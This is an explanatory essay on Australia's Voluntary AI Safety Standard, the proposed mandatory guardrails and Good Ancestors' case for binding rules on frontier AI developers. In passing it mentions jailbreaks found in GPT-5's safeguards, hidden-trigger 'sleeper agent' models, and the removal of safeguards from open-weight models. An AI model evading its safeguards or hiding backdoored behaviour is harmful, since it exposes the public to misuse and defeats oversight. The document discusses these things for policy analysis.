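# Greg Sadler and Good Ancestors on Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard

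## The Voluntary Standard and the mandatory rules proposed beside it

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), a guide to using artificial intelligence (AI) safely, on 5 September 2024. It consists of ten practices, which the department calls guardrails. Businesses could adopt them immediately, but no organisation has to follow them. On the same day, the department published a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), about making a very similar list of ten guardrails compulsory for AI that could do serious harm. The proposals paper was open for comment for four weeks and had no legal force.

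Both documents came from a consultation the government began in 2023. In its interim response in January 2024, the government reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient to prevent harm. So when the department published the Voluntary Standard, it already thought that voluntary measures were not enough, at least in high-risk settings. It published the standard anyway because good practice varied between organisations and businesses found it hard to work out what they ought to do.

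Good Ancestors, which wanted binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, responded to the proposals paper. In its *Submission No 18 Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), it described itself as a charity "dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity" (existential risks threaten human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe). Greg Sadler, its chief executive, previously spent 15 years in the Australian Public Service, including time at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Home Affairs and the Attorney-General's Department. These details come from Luke Freeman's notice of a workshop, planned for 30 September 2024, at which Sadler was to help members of the public write submissions on the proposals paper.

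### The ten voluntary guardrails

In plain terms, an organisation that adopts the Voluntary Standard undertakes to:

1. Put someone in charge of AI, adopt an AI strategy, train staff, and publish how these arrangements work.
2. Assess the risks of each AI system, repeatedly, and act to reduce them.
3. Secure its AI systems, and know where their data comes from and how good it is.
4. Test systems against written criteria before deployment, and monitor them afterwards.
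5. Make sure that a competent person can oversee each system and step in.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI, when it plays a part in a decision about them, and when it generated what they are looking at.
7. Give people a way to challenge how the organisation uses AI and what comes of it.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with the other organisations in the supply chain.
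9. Keep records, including an inventory of AI systems, from which an outsider could judge compliance.
10. Consult the people whom a system affects, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

Full adoption means all ten. The department stresses in its web version, *The 10 guardrails*, that the standard creates no new legal duties.

The guardrails formally apply to every organisation in the supply chain, including developers, who build or train AI models and systems, and deployers, who use an AI system to provide a product or service or to run their own work. But the detailed guidance is mostly for deployers. The department explains in its *Introduction to the standard* that deployers make up most of the Australian businesses that use AI and had the greatest need for help, and that the "more complex guidance" for developers would come in the next version. (The department replaced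 the standard with simpler guidance in October 2025.) The standard does give developers some instructions. Guardrail 8, for instance, lists things they should tell deployers, including a system's capabilities and limitations, known risks and relevant test results, so far as commercial secrecy allows.

Otherwise the standard affects developers mainly through contracts. Its procurement guidance advises deployers to agree with their suppliers on matters such as data practices, monitoring and incident reporting, and to write the terms into the contract. How well this works presumably depends on the buyer. The department's example is NewCo, a fictional retailer with 50 employees and an annual turnover of $3.5 million, which wants a customer-service chatbot. A firm of that size could choose between suppliers, but it probably couldn't negotiate over how a large AI company trains or tests its models.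 In the example, NewCo's own caution is its main protection. The head of sales tests the chatbot with a planned discount, finds bias in its outputs, and decides to use it only internally. In the version where NewCo ignores the standard, the chatbot goes live within a week and offers unauthorised discounts only to customers who report that they are male.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources regards general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can handle many kinds of task, as riskier than narrow AI or ordinary software doing the same job. People can interact with general-purpose systems in more ways, the systems' behaviour is harder to predict, and they depend on large and varied training data. Yet the only step in the ten guardrails that singles out these systems is in Guardrail 4, which includes adversarial testing such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke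 harmful behaviour. Deployers will usually run these tests, and the department concedes in the proposals paper that they may lack the insight or resources to deal with risks that arise in training a model.

### What the proposals paper would have made compulsory

The argument for binding rules was largely about timing. Australian laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and much else already apply to AI, but many of them bind users rather than developers and tend to take effect after harm has happened. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted duties that apply before a system reaches the market, as Australia already requires for medicines and medical devices.

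Which systems would these duties cover? Where an organisation knows or can foresee what an AI system is for, it would decide whether the use is high-risk by weighing six principles. Five of them name a kind of harm:

- harm to a person's human rights
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
- harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups
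- harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law

The sixth principle is the severity and extent of those harms, including their likelihood. In employment, software that reads CVs and determines who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not.

The European Union and Canada (in a draft law) had instead listed high-risk uses. The department worried that a list would catch harmless uses within a sensitive field. Principles avoid this but provide less certainty, because they contain no threshold and two firms could reach different answers about the same staff-rostering tool. The department had not settled on an approach and asked respondents which they preferred.

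Neither approach fits a model that has no particular use. The department proposed a separate definition for general-purpose AI models, which it adapted from the Canadian draft. The definition would cover models that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes, directly or inside other systems. It includes no measure of capability, so read literally it covers a small, dated language model as well as a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

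The proposals paper is not consistent about how many of these models the rules should bind. In one passage the high-risk category takes in only "advanced, highly-capable" models whose applications nobody can fully foresee. In another, the government "proposes to apply mandatory guardrails to all GPAI models" (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI), on the ground that such models pose unforeseeable risks. Yet question 6 of the consultation is whether the guardrails should apply to all of them, and question 7 invites other ways of drawing the line, such as the advice of a scientific panel or a threshold of computing power, with 10^25 and 10^26 as examples. (The glossary explains the unit, FLOPS, as operations per second, which is a measure of how fast a computer runs. The American and European thresholds of this size count the total operations that go into training a model.)

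Guardrails for all general-purpose models would apply to many small developers, including businesses that only adapt someone else's model, because the department's draft definition of a developer includes those who "adapt or combine" models. A high threshold would limit the guardrails to a few large companies, most of them outside Australia. The European Union had chosen a middle course, with minimum duties for every general-purpose model and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The department asked whether Australia, too, might need different guardrails for different models.

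It also offered three ways of putting the guardrails into law, and named no favourite:

- **Domain-specific changes.** Each existing law would take in the guardrails as needed. Businesses and regulators know these laws already, and firms that work in a single sector would face less duplication. But duties before release could exist only where a law already allows for them, and some regulators might give AI a low priority.
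- **Framework legislation.** One new Act would hold the definitions and the guardrails, but they would bind nobody until other laws referred to them. Existing regulators would enforce them. Definitions would be consistent across the economy, while gaps in the regulators' powers would remain.
- **An Australian AI Act.** The duties would apply in their own right, under an independent regulator, and would give way where an existing law already did the same work. The department saw a risk of overlapping obligations, and expected that finding or creating the regulator would take time and money.

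For anyone mainly concerned with frontier models, the choice between these options matters more than the wording of the guardrails. The department warned that framework legislation might not cover developers at all, because existing regulators' powers are too narrow. It expected only an AI Act to cover developers.

### Where the two lists differ

The department describes the first nine guardrails in the two lists as closely aligned, with the tenth as the exception. The headings of those nine are identical, but the detail under them differs.

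| Guardrail | Voluntary Standard | Proposals paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Accountability | Accountable leaders, a strategy and staff training | Much the same, with the accountability process made public |
| 2. Risk management | The organisation sets its own risk tolerance and assesses each system | Organisations use the high-risk principles; general-purpose developers address all foreseeable uses by their clients |
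| 3. Data | Documented data sources, privacy and cybersecurity practices | Adds that data must be lawful, free of child abuse material, and from disclosed sources |
| 4. Testing | Tests against the organisation's own criteria; red teaming for general-purpose systems | Developers test before release, and search general-purpose models for dangerous or emergent capabilities |
| 5. Human oversight | A competent person answers for each system | Adds that developers build in the means to oversee and intervene |
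| 6. Disclosure | Labels or watermarks where stakeholders expect them | Best efforts to make AI-generated output detectable |
| 7. Challenge | A process for concerns and review | Much the same, with the duty on deployers |
| 8. Supply chain | Developers share what they can; contracts settle the rest | Developers must inform deployers, who must report incidents and major failures back |
| 9. Records | An inventory and documents for each system | Similar records, which authorities can demand; developers disclose certain large training runs |
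| 10. | Engagement with stakeholders | Conformity assessment |

The lists therefore differ in more than the tenth guardrail. Most of the mandatory version's additions apply to developers, unsurprisingly, since the department had postponed its guidance for them. The largest addition, which has no counterpart in the Voluntary Standard, is under guardrail 9. Any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the Australian Government.

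The tenth guardrail in the Voluntary Standard is engagement with stakeholders, the people an organisation's system affects. The department also calls this engagement critical in the proposals paper, but does not give it a separate guardrail there. The tenth proposed mandatory guardrail is a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the rules. An organisation would have needed an assessment before placing a high-risk system on the market, at intervals afterwards, and after retraining or any other change that significantly affected compliance. If the system passed, the organisation would have received a certificate to show the public.

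The Voluntary Standard, by contrast, does not require anyone outside the organisation to check anything. The closest it comes is the system audit in guardrail 4, but the organisation decides whether the risk warrants one. The team that developed the system should not lead the audit. Guardrail 9 covers records that would let third parties assess compliance, but it does not give them a right to see those records.

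The mandatory list guaranteed only limited outside checking, though. The department wrote that developers, a third party, or a government body could carry out the assessment, and that the choice might depend on who had the expertise. If developers had assessed themselves, the only outside check would have been the authorities' power to call for records. That is more than the Voluntary Standard provides, but much less than independent testing of a model before release.

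### How the government presented them

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, presented the two documents as stages of one plan. He said at his *Press conference on AI guardrails policy* that the mandatory guardrails would take time, but that the standard would let businesses "get cracking right away" and prepare in the meantime. In his media release, *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), he also said the standard would provide certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails".

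Husic supported this with figures from the Responsible AI Index, a study by the government's National AI Centre. Around 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but less than a third were following best practice. If most firms mean well but don't know what to do, practical guidance is a sensible response. But the figures describe Australian businesses in general, so they are weak evidence of how the few companies that build frontier models would behave under voluntary rules.

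He insisted that some enforceable framework was necessary but was vague about nearly everything else. Journalists asked when the mandatory guardrails would be in place and whether there would be fines, and he pointed to the consultation. They also asked whether the guardrails would apply to overseas companies, and he did not answer. That gap is awkward because most of the highly capable models come from abroad.

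The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also indicated in the Voluntary Standard that it expected binding rules. It told organisations under guardrail 9 that their records would be the foundation for demonstrating compliance with future regulation through conformity assessments. However, it said in the disclaimer at the front that the publication did not commit the Commonwealth to any particular course of action.

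## Good Ancestors' case for binding duties on frontier developers

Good Ancestors has published very little about the Voluntary Standard itself. Its clearest comment is a recommendation in its *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, which it publicised in May 2025, that the government take the standard "beyond general principles" and add specific safety guidance for advanced AI systems. This criticism of the standard's content seems fair, since only one step in the ten guardrails singles out general-purpose AI.

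Good Ancestors makes its case for binding duties mainly in its October 2024 response to the proposals paper, one of over 300 responses the department received. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, its summary of that response, the charity supports the broad direction of the proposals. It credits the department with acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through weaponisation, and with discussing loss of control and accidents involving agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Its criticisms are about which organisations should carry which duties.

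The response represents only Good Ancestors' views. The consultation was less than half as long as the previous one, and the charity had no time to coordinate a common view with Australians for AI Safety, a campaign it helps organise and that Sadler speaks for.

### Why voluntary commitments were not enough

Good Ancestors thought some of the proposed guardrails "could make a real difference when applied to leading AI labs". Its example was the duty to set up procedures for identifying and managing foreseeable risks.

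The leading companies already did some of this. Good Ancestors noted in *Horizon 2* (2025), a later submission on cybersecurity, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind voluntarily published safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous capabilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. But no regulation required developers to check their models for dangerous knowledge or stopped them from releasing models that had it. A company could therefore weaken its framework or never write one.

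The charity's best example of why duties should be binding was OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI warned in 2025 that the model might help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and added safeguards. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute then found several jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals). Australians for AI Safety concluded in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that voluntary safeguards were not appropriate for risks this severe.

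This evidence only partly supports the conclusion. It shows that the safeguards had gaps, but a legal duty alone would not have closed them, and OpenAI had assessed and disclosed the risk without one. The stronger reason for a binding rule is that it would also cover developers that do not look for such risks or do not disclose what they find.

By August 2025 Good Ancestors had a fairly concrete idea of what the law should contain. In *Horizon 2* it proposed an Australian AI Act with these features:

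- **Transparency.** Developers would have to publish a safety framework, and a detailed "Model Scorecard" for each model. They would disclose, among other things, its offensive cyber capabilities, its potential for deception and the risks of its operating autonomously.
- **Power to adopt standards.** A regulator or minister could require developers and deployers to follow internationally recognised safety standards as these emerged, much as Australia does in telecommunications and aviation.
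- **Stricter treatment of open-weight models.** These are models whose parameters anyone can download. Their safeguards would have to be harder to remove.

The charity also wanted developers to test for safety during development, and not only before deployment.

### The objection to a single set of guardrails

Good Ancestors' main criticism of the proposals paper was that a single set of guardrails for all models, systems, developers and deployers would probably lead to "overregulation, underregulation, or both". Good Ancestors' summary gives no examples, but the tenth mandatory guardrail, conformity assessment, illustrates the problem.

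Under a broad definition of general-purpose AI, a small business that adapts an existing language model to answer questions about its products would need a conformity assessment. If the law required an expensive outside assessment, the business might give up on a fairly harmless product. Self-assessment would be manageable for the business, but it would also let a frontier developer certify its own model. A compromise might still be too burdensome for the small business and too lenient for the frontier developer, which is presumably what the charity meant by "both".

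Good Ancestors somewhat overstated what the department had proposed, though. It described the guardrails as applying "across all AI models and systems", but they would not have covered ordinary low-risk software. Its description was more accurate for general-purpose AI. In *Regulating AI*, the Victorian Law Reform Commission also understood the proposal to cover all general-purpose systems automatically. Even for those systems, the department had put different duties on developers and deployers under several of the headings, and had asked whether different models needed different guardrails. The objection was therefore more an answer to a question the department had left open than a rejection of its plan.

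The charity has not fully solved the problem itself. *Horizon 2* aims its transparency rules at "leading labs and new AI models" but does not define a leading lab, and the duty to publish a scorecard for each model applies, as written, to AI developers in general. The election scorecard its campaign publicised in Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* was broader still, with a request that parties support mandatory guardrails and clear liability for developers and deployers of high-risk and general-purpose AI. A summary for voters has to be short, but a law along these lines would have much the same scope as the one Good Ancestors had criticised.

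Good Ancestors attached to its response a detailed comparison of how the European Union's AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act bear on the best way to define "high-risk AI" and "general purpose AI". The charity's summary does not include its conclusions.

The Canadian bill was a natural comparison because the department had adapted its definition of general-purpose AI from that bill. The bill was also contentious. The AI company Cohere told Canadian legislators that its "high-impact" category was materially broader than the EU's "high-risk" one. The bill also left the key obligations for both high-impact and general-purpose systems to later regulations, and Sookman (2023) objected in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that Parliament would neither make nor guide the essential decisions. The bill died after long delays (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025, *Missed opportunities in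 AI regulation*).

Good Ancestors later published a white paper asking for an AI Act with "flexible regulations for defining high-risk systems". This suggests that it, too, would leave much of the detail to regulations. That makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but Sookman's objection would also apply unless the Act itself set out how ministers should use their power to make regulations.

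### Who can manage the risk

Good Ancestors continued its argument in a submission to the Australian Treasury's review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law, which opened on 15 October 2024 and took submissions until 12 November. *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, the charity's summary of its submission, says developers should have to "internalise the risks of harm from their systems", meaning bear the cost of those risks. Otherwise, it argues, the cost would fall on Australian businesses that use AI and often lack the tools to manage it.

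Good Ancestors gave several reasons why AI strains consumer law. Rules that treat all technologies alike may not account for the distinctive features of generative AI, including how it behaves and how many companies stand between the developer and the customer. An AI accident could also do far more damage than an ordinary faulty product. And businesses are under pressure to adopt AI even when they can't assess it, so the law will deter carelessness only if regulators detect most risky behaviour and the penalties are large enough.

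The charity also urged policymakers to plan for the AI systems of the coming years rather than those already on sale. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, another Good Ancestors submission from that period, gave an example of how fast AI can change. GPT-3.5 had managed only basic cyberattacks, but in research the charity cited, its successor GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of "one-day" vulnerabilities (publicly known flaws that some users have not yet patched).

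Good Ancestors suggested that reform start with two kinds of document that developers already produced, model cards and responsible scaling policies. Model cards describe a model's capabilities and limits, and responsible scaling policies tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Good Ancestors thought AI should meet safety expectations like those in aviation.

Consumer law is a reasonable way to deal with a chatbot that misleads a customer. But the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have bought anything from the developer, and compensation after a catastrophe would come too late for many of them.

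When Good Ancestors released its *AI Legislation Stress Test*, a survey of experts, in August 2025, Sadler said the law should assign each risk to whoever is best placed to deal with it. He compared making Australian businesses responsible for risks inside a developer's "black box" to telling people to install their own airbags and crumple zones.

NewCo, the department's fictional retailer, is a useful test case for this principle, although Good Ancestors has not used this example. Suppose NewCo buys a customer-service chatbot built on a large company's general-purpose model and tries to follow all ten voluntary guardrails.

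| Guardrail | What NewCo can do itself | What depends on the model's developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Accountability | Put its head of sales in charge and train her | Nothing |
| 2. Risk management | Assess the effects on its customers and limit how it uses the chatbot | Known risks and dangerous capabilities of the model |
| 3. Data | Protect its customers' information | The source and quality of the training data |
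| 4. Testing | Try out likely questions, check for bias and monitor the answers | Tests before release, and retraining to remove a fault |
| 5. Human oversight | Have staff review answers and switch the chatbot off | Controls built into the model |
| 6. Disclosure | Tell customers that they are talking to AI | Watermarks that the model adds to its output |
| 7. Challenge | Handle complaints and correct mistakes | Information about why the model went wrong |
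| 8. Supply chain | Ask questions and report faults | The answers, and notice of changes to the model |
| 9. Records | List its systems and keep its own test results | Records of training and evaluation |
| 10. Engagement | Consult staff and customers | Nothing |

NewCo's head of sales can find the bias in the department's example by testing, without knowing how the developer trained the model. NewCo can also modify the system around the model or keep the chatbot away from customers.

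The deployer also has a legal reason to take care. *Applying and adopting the standard through examples*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and the department points to similar protections in Australia. Putting the duty on the deployer seems right for this kind of harm.

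Suppose the same model can also give a criminal real help with a cyberattack. NewCo's tests with discount codes would not reveal that. They would also be unlikely to reveal a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until it meets a hidden trigger such as a date or a keyword. Good Ancestors wrote in *Horizon 2* that there was no technical method for identifying such models, so even a much larger buyer could have missed one.

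NewCo could refuse to buy, and the department's other examples show that this can work. EcoRetail, another fictional retailer, rejects a facial recognition system, partly because the vendor can't explain where its dataset came from. ManufaxCo, a manufacturer, switches vendors because its voice recognition model recognises some accents poorly. In both cases the fault would have hurt the buyer's own staff, customers or reputation, so the buyer had a good reason to act. NewCo has much less reason to turn down a good chatbot because a stranger might misuse the underlying model, and refusing wouldn't stop the stranger from using it.

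### Developers as the chokepoint

*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist about the stress test, extends this reasoning from one purchase to national security. It calls AI developers "the chokepoint for many of these threats". A few companies build the most capable models and very many organisations use them, so one developer's safeguard can protect people across thousands of deployments. Having each deployer add it would be slower and often impossible.

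Good Ancestors accepts that existing regulators have most AI risks under control, and it wants powers over deployers as well as developers. Sadler said nobody disputed that the medicines regulator was best placed to manage AI in medical devices, or the aviation regulator AI in aviation. He complained that nobody was in charge of the broader risks of general-purpose models.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for the chokepoint argument, because once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the model or patch every copy. Good Ancestors cited research in which removing the safeguards raised models' compliance with dangerous requests from less than about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. The chokepoint for these models exists only until release, which supports the charity's call for stricter standards before then, but also means that Australian law could do little about a model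 that a foreign developer had already put online.

### Reaching developers abroad

That is a serious difficulty, because most frontier developers are outside Australia. Good Ancestors answered in 2024 that Australia "needs to be courageous" and ensure its domestic regulations shape global behaviour. It does not explain in its summary how a fairly small market would do this.

Good Ancestors gave its best explanation a year later, when it proposed a power to adopt standards. If Australia enforced recognised international standards, companies would find it harder to accuse the country of overreach, and other governments could adopt the same rules. Australia had also endorsed the Group of Seven's Hiroshima process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but had not put it into domestic law. Good Ancestors wanted the government to require compliance with the code and to say publicly when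 a company might be in breach.

This looks more achievable than a uniquely Australian set of rules, since a company that already follows a standard elsewhere would lose little by following it in Australia. But Australia would also have less influence, because it would mostly be supporting standards that others had helped to write. A developer that disliked those standards could still release its models late in Australia, or not at all.

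Before the 2025 election, Sadler wrote in Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* that an Australian AI Act had merit as policy but might face "a rocky political path". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X, had complained to the American government about Australia's plans for high-risk models. In the same submission, it urged President Trump to bring another Australian technology law, the News Media Bargaining Code, into a trade dispute.

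### An Australian AI safety institute

Sadler's more immediate proposal was a public institute with the expertise to examine frontier models. He argued in the same article that it would protect Australian interests without the political risks of an AI Act. He said it would give Australia a say in discussions with its allies and make it less dependent on them for technical knowledge, which other countries could otherwise use as leverage in negotiations. He also thought deregulation in the United States made frontier companies less likely to deal with risks at the source.

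Sadler had made the case to a Senate committee on 16 August 2024, three weeks before the department published the Voluntary Standard. Australia already had a National AI Centre, but its job was to promote adoption, which he thought competed with safety. He wanted an institute on the British model, "tasked specifically to think about these frontier safety risks". Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, quoted this evidence and recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. In its written submission, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, Good Ancestors proposed that the institute evaluate advanced systems, drive research on their safety and work with similar bodies abroad.

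Australia signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, which Good Ancestors read as a commitment to create or expand an AI safety institute. By August 2025, the charity counted Australia as the only signatory without one.

Sadler also made an economic argument. In August 2024, he said the government would miss its economic ambitions for AI unless it satisfied Australians that it was working to make AI safe. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) proposed spending $8 million to $50 million a year on the institute, and compared this with estimates that AI could add $45 billion to $600 billion a year to the economy by 2030. The comparison makes the institute look cheap, but it doesn't show how much of that value the institute would produce. Australians might trust AI more because a public body tests it, or they might barely notice. The safety case for the institute is stronger,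 because even its critics would probably accept that a government needs people who understand the models.

The government announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler welcomed it as one of the key measures experts had been calling for. But Good Ancestors had also asked for an AI Act that year, and in *Horizon 2* it had wanted the institute to be a technical body, not a regulator. Such an institute can test the models it gets access to and warn ministers about them, but it would need a separate law to make developers hand over models before release or fix the problems its tests found.

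## The cases for existing law and for economy-wide guardrails

The organisations that responded to the proposals paper disagreed about whether Australia needed such a law. Some wanted the government to rely on guidance and existing law, and to write AI-specific rules only where those fell short. Others wanted binding guardrails for high-risk AI in every sector, so that banks and welfare agencies would have duties as well as frontier developers.

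### Existing law first

Probably the most careful argument for existing law is the Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The commission, an independent body that advises the Australian Government on economic and social policy, proposed three steps:

1. Check whether existing laws and regulators already deal with the risk. If they do, add nothing.
2. If there is a gap, try to close it by clarifying or amending those laws, and give regulators the money and training to enforce them.
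3. Only then consider a new rule, and adopt it only if its benefits exceed its costs.

The commission would also judge an AI system's risk against what people would otherwise use, rather than against perfection. The benchmark for a self-driving car is a competent human driver. In a rural clinic that can't find enough staff, the alternative to an imperfect diagnostic tool may be no tool at all, and a rule that kept the imperfect tool out could leave patients worse off.

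The commission concluded that Australia should not have an AI Act. Courts would have to settle the Act's scope, and a ruling in competition law might not carry over to health care. Businesses would have to follow an untested law alongside rules that courts had already interpreted. The department had worried that existing regulators might give AI a low priority, but the commission replied that governments control those priorities and can pay for more staff.

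The Productivity Commission kept to this position in August 2025, when it called for a pause in the work on mandatory guardrails, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The final report of the same inquiry, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), again treats AI-specific regulation as a last resort. In it, the commission estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's GDP over a decade, with considerable uncertainty. That figure shows why the commission worried about stifling AI, but it isn't an estimate of what guardrails would cost.

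Good Ancestors agrees with some of this. Sadler was content to leave medical devices to the medicines regulator. The Productivity Commission wrote that parties should be accountable for risks they can effectively manage, and that users have little control over the quality of the technology. This is very close to the principle behind Sadler's airbag comparison.

The commission and Good Ancestors disagree about general-purpose models. The commission thought rules based on hypothetical uses would be ineffective or too restrictive, and that it was "better to wait and see how the technology develops". Good Ancestors instead advised the Treasury to plan for the systems of the coming years. The commission's own reasoning partly supports the charity. The commission was willing to rely on negligence and consumer law where harms are "reversible and compensable", and an engineered pandemic would be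 neither.

Waiting also works only if someone monitors AI in the meantime. Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, responded to the commission's interim report by urging the government to set up a national body to monitor AI's capabilities and risks. Good Ancestors wanted an AI safety institute to do much the same job.

The charity's case is weaker on costs and benefits. Its summaries of its submissions include no estimate of how much its proposed duties would reduce expected harm, or how much developers would have to spend to comply. Someone who accepts the commission's third step would want at least rough estimates of both.

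The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised a different objection in its *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. It called the guardrails "blanket solutions" because the government had not said what they should achieve in each sector. Testing, for example, could mean looking for discrimination in criminal justice, or for unreliable equipment in critical infrastructure. Organisations that didn't know what to test for might spend money on generic tests that missed the real problem.

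This is a good objection to guardrail 4 as a rule for deployers. It is weaker against tests of frontier models, because the purpose of those tests doesn't depend much on the sector. A developer checking whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent is looking for the same thing whether its customers are banks or hospitals. Good Ancestors agrees that one set of guardrails won't fit everyone, but its summary doesn't set objectives for particular sectors.

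The center's main example was Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian Government introduced in 2016 to recover welfare payments. The scheme sent over 700,000 debt notices, 470,000 of which were wrong. The center blamed poor supervision and an unlawful method of calculating debts, and argued that rules about AI would distract from failures like these. It wanted human oversight, legal checks and clear accountability for decisions.

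The center seems right about the cause, but its remedy looks a lot like guardrails 1, 5 and 7. Robodebt is also a poor example for relying on existing law, since the scheme was already unlawful and the notices still went out. Good Ancestors' duties on frontier developers would not have helped either, because the fault lay with the agency that used the system. If anything, Robodebt is an argument for guardrails that cover deployers across the economy.

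Ai Group, an employers' organisation, was friendlier to the guardrails and supported most of them in principle in its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. But it worried that small firms might have to hire compliance officers or consultants with money they would otherwise spend on research. It also said that continuing duties to monitor a system would tie its seller and buyer together for longer than usual, which could discourage small firms from building AI at all, and that sharing test results could expose trade secrets.

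Ai Group gave no estimate of these costs. It asked for grants, templates, a phased introduction and certification that took account of a company's size. It wanted the law to combine domain-specific changes with framework legislation.

Good Ancestors' approach would suit Ai Group's smaller members fairly well, because the most demanding duties would fall on a few large developers. But the charity also wants powers over deployers, and it doesn't explain in its summaries what a small deployer would have to do or who would pay.

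### Guardrails across the economy

Much of the case for broader rules came from academics. In its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney agreed with the Productivity Commission that AI should be regulated mainly through laws that treat all technologies alike. But it thought that reforming these laws one at a time would produce inconsistencies and confusing overlaps while harms continued. For instance, it is unclear how the defences in consumer law apply when a fault in an AI product appears only after the sale. The institute thought that either framework legislation or an AI Act could work if Parliament drafted it well.

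It also addressed the worry about small firms. The guardrails would cover only high-risk AI, so they probably wouldn't apply to small firms' most common uses of AI, such as data entry, fraud detection and marketing automation. That is reassuring for NewCo, but less so for a small company that builds recruitment software, which could count as high-risk.

The institute's proposal on who should check compliance bears directly on Good Ancestors' concerns. The institute didn't think self-assessment was enough, and suggested outside auditors for most high-risk systems and a regulator for the riskiest. This would stop a frontier developer from certifying its own model. But the institute conceded that there was no accepted method for such audits yet. A 2021 New York City law required bias audits of hiring algorithms, but companies sidestepped the requirements or failed to publish poor results.

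The other proposal would make whoever is responsible for a decision legally liable for it by default, even if AI made the decision, unless they could show that someone else was at fault. Suppose a lender's AI system unlawfully refuses someone a loan. The applicant could sue the lender without first working out which company in the supply chain had caused the error. To avoid liability, the lender would have to prove that someone else, such as the developer, was at fault.

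This is good for the applicant, but it is in tension with Good Ancestors' view that developers should bear the risks of their systems. A small lender would have to prove a fault in a model it can't examine. The two are compatible only if developers must also disclose enough for the lender to prove the fault.

Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), a group of 13 academics, argued for an AI Act in a submission with the same title as the proposals paper. Their main reason, which was also the department's, was that most existing laws apply only after harm is done. They didn't think the guardrails were a complete answer, but saw them as a step the government could take immediately.

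They were also open to varying the rules, with stricter standards for the public sector and exemptions for some heavily regulated industries. A central AI body would keep the scheme up to date. The details, including which general-purpose systems count as high-risk, would go into disallowable instruments, which are binding rules that the executive makes and Parliament can strike down.

Good Ancestors' main criticism of the proposals paper, its objection to a single set of guardrails, is an argument against uniform rules but not against an economy-wide law whose rules vary. The charity seems to accept this, since it also asked for an AI Act with flexible regulations in its white paper. Disallowable instruments would partly address Sookman's complaint about the Canadian bill, because Parliament would keep a veto.

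A Senate committee that had heard Sadler's evidence in August 2024 went further and recommended an AI Act in *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of its November 2024 report. The Act would define high-risk AI by principles, with a list of examples that expressly included general-purpose models. The committee feared that if the government amended one law at a time, some rights would "fall through the cracks" and Parliament would constantly have to update many Acts. It accepted that an AI Act might duplicate existing rules, but thought the benefits outweighed this. It also observed that support for adapting existing laws came particularly from the big companies developing general-purpose models.

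The committee drew on Good Ancestors' submission when it discussed catastrophic risks, and both favour an AI Act. They differ over scope, as the committee was mainly concerned with high-risk uses throughout the economy, while Good Ancestors has published little about how an Act should treat, for example, an employer's use of AI to sort job applications.

Two senators from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, they would accept an AI Act only to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They expected such an Act to hold back productivity when growth was already close to stagnant. But they also called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace", and quoted the department's admission that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm before it occurred.

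These views are compatible, because a government can amend old laws quickly. The senators supported extending work health and safety law to genuine AI risks, but they offered few amendments of their own. Good Ancestors could accept their test and argue that frontier models pass it. The department had expected that only an AI Act would cover developers.

### Whether every general-purpose model is high-risk

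The Senate committee listed general-purpose models in large part because of their developers' secrecy, market power, and use of copyrighted and personal material. When the committee gave Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training, Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data and referred to its privacy policy. Some companies objected that the guardrails would be burdensome. The committee answered that a firm with the resources to develop these models could afford to comply.

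That is convincing for Google, Meta and Amazon. It is much less convincing for a small Australian business that only adapts someone else's model.

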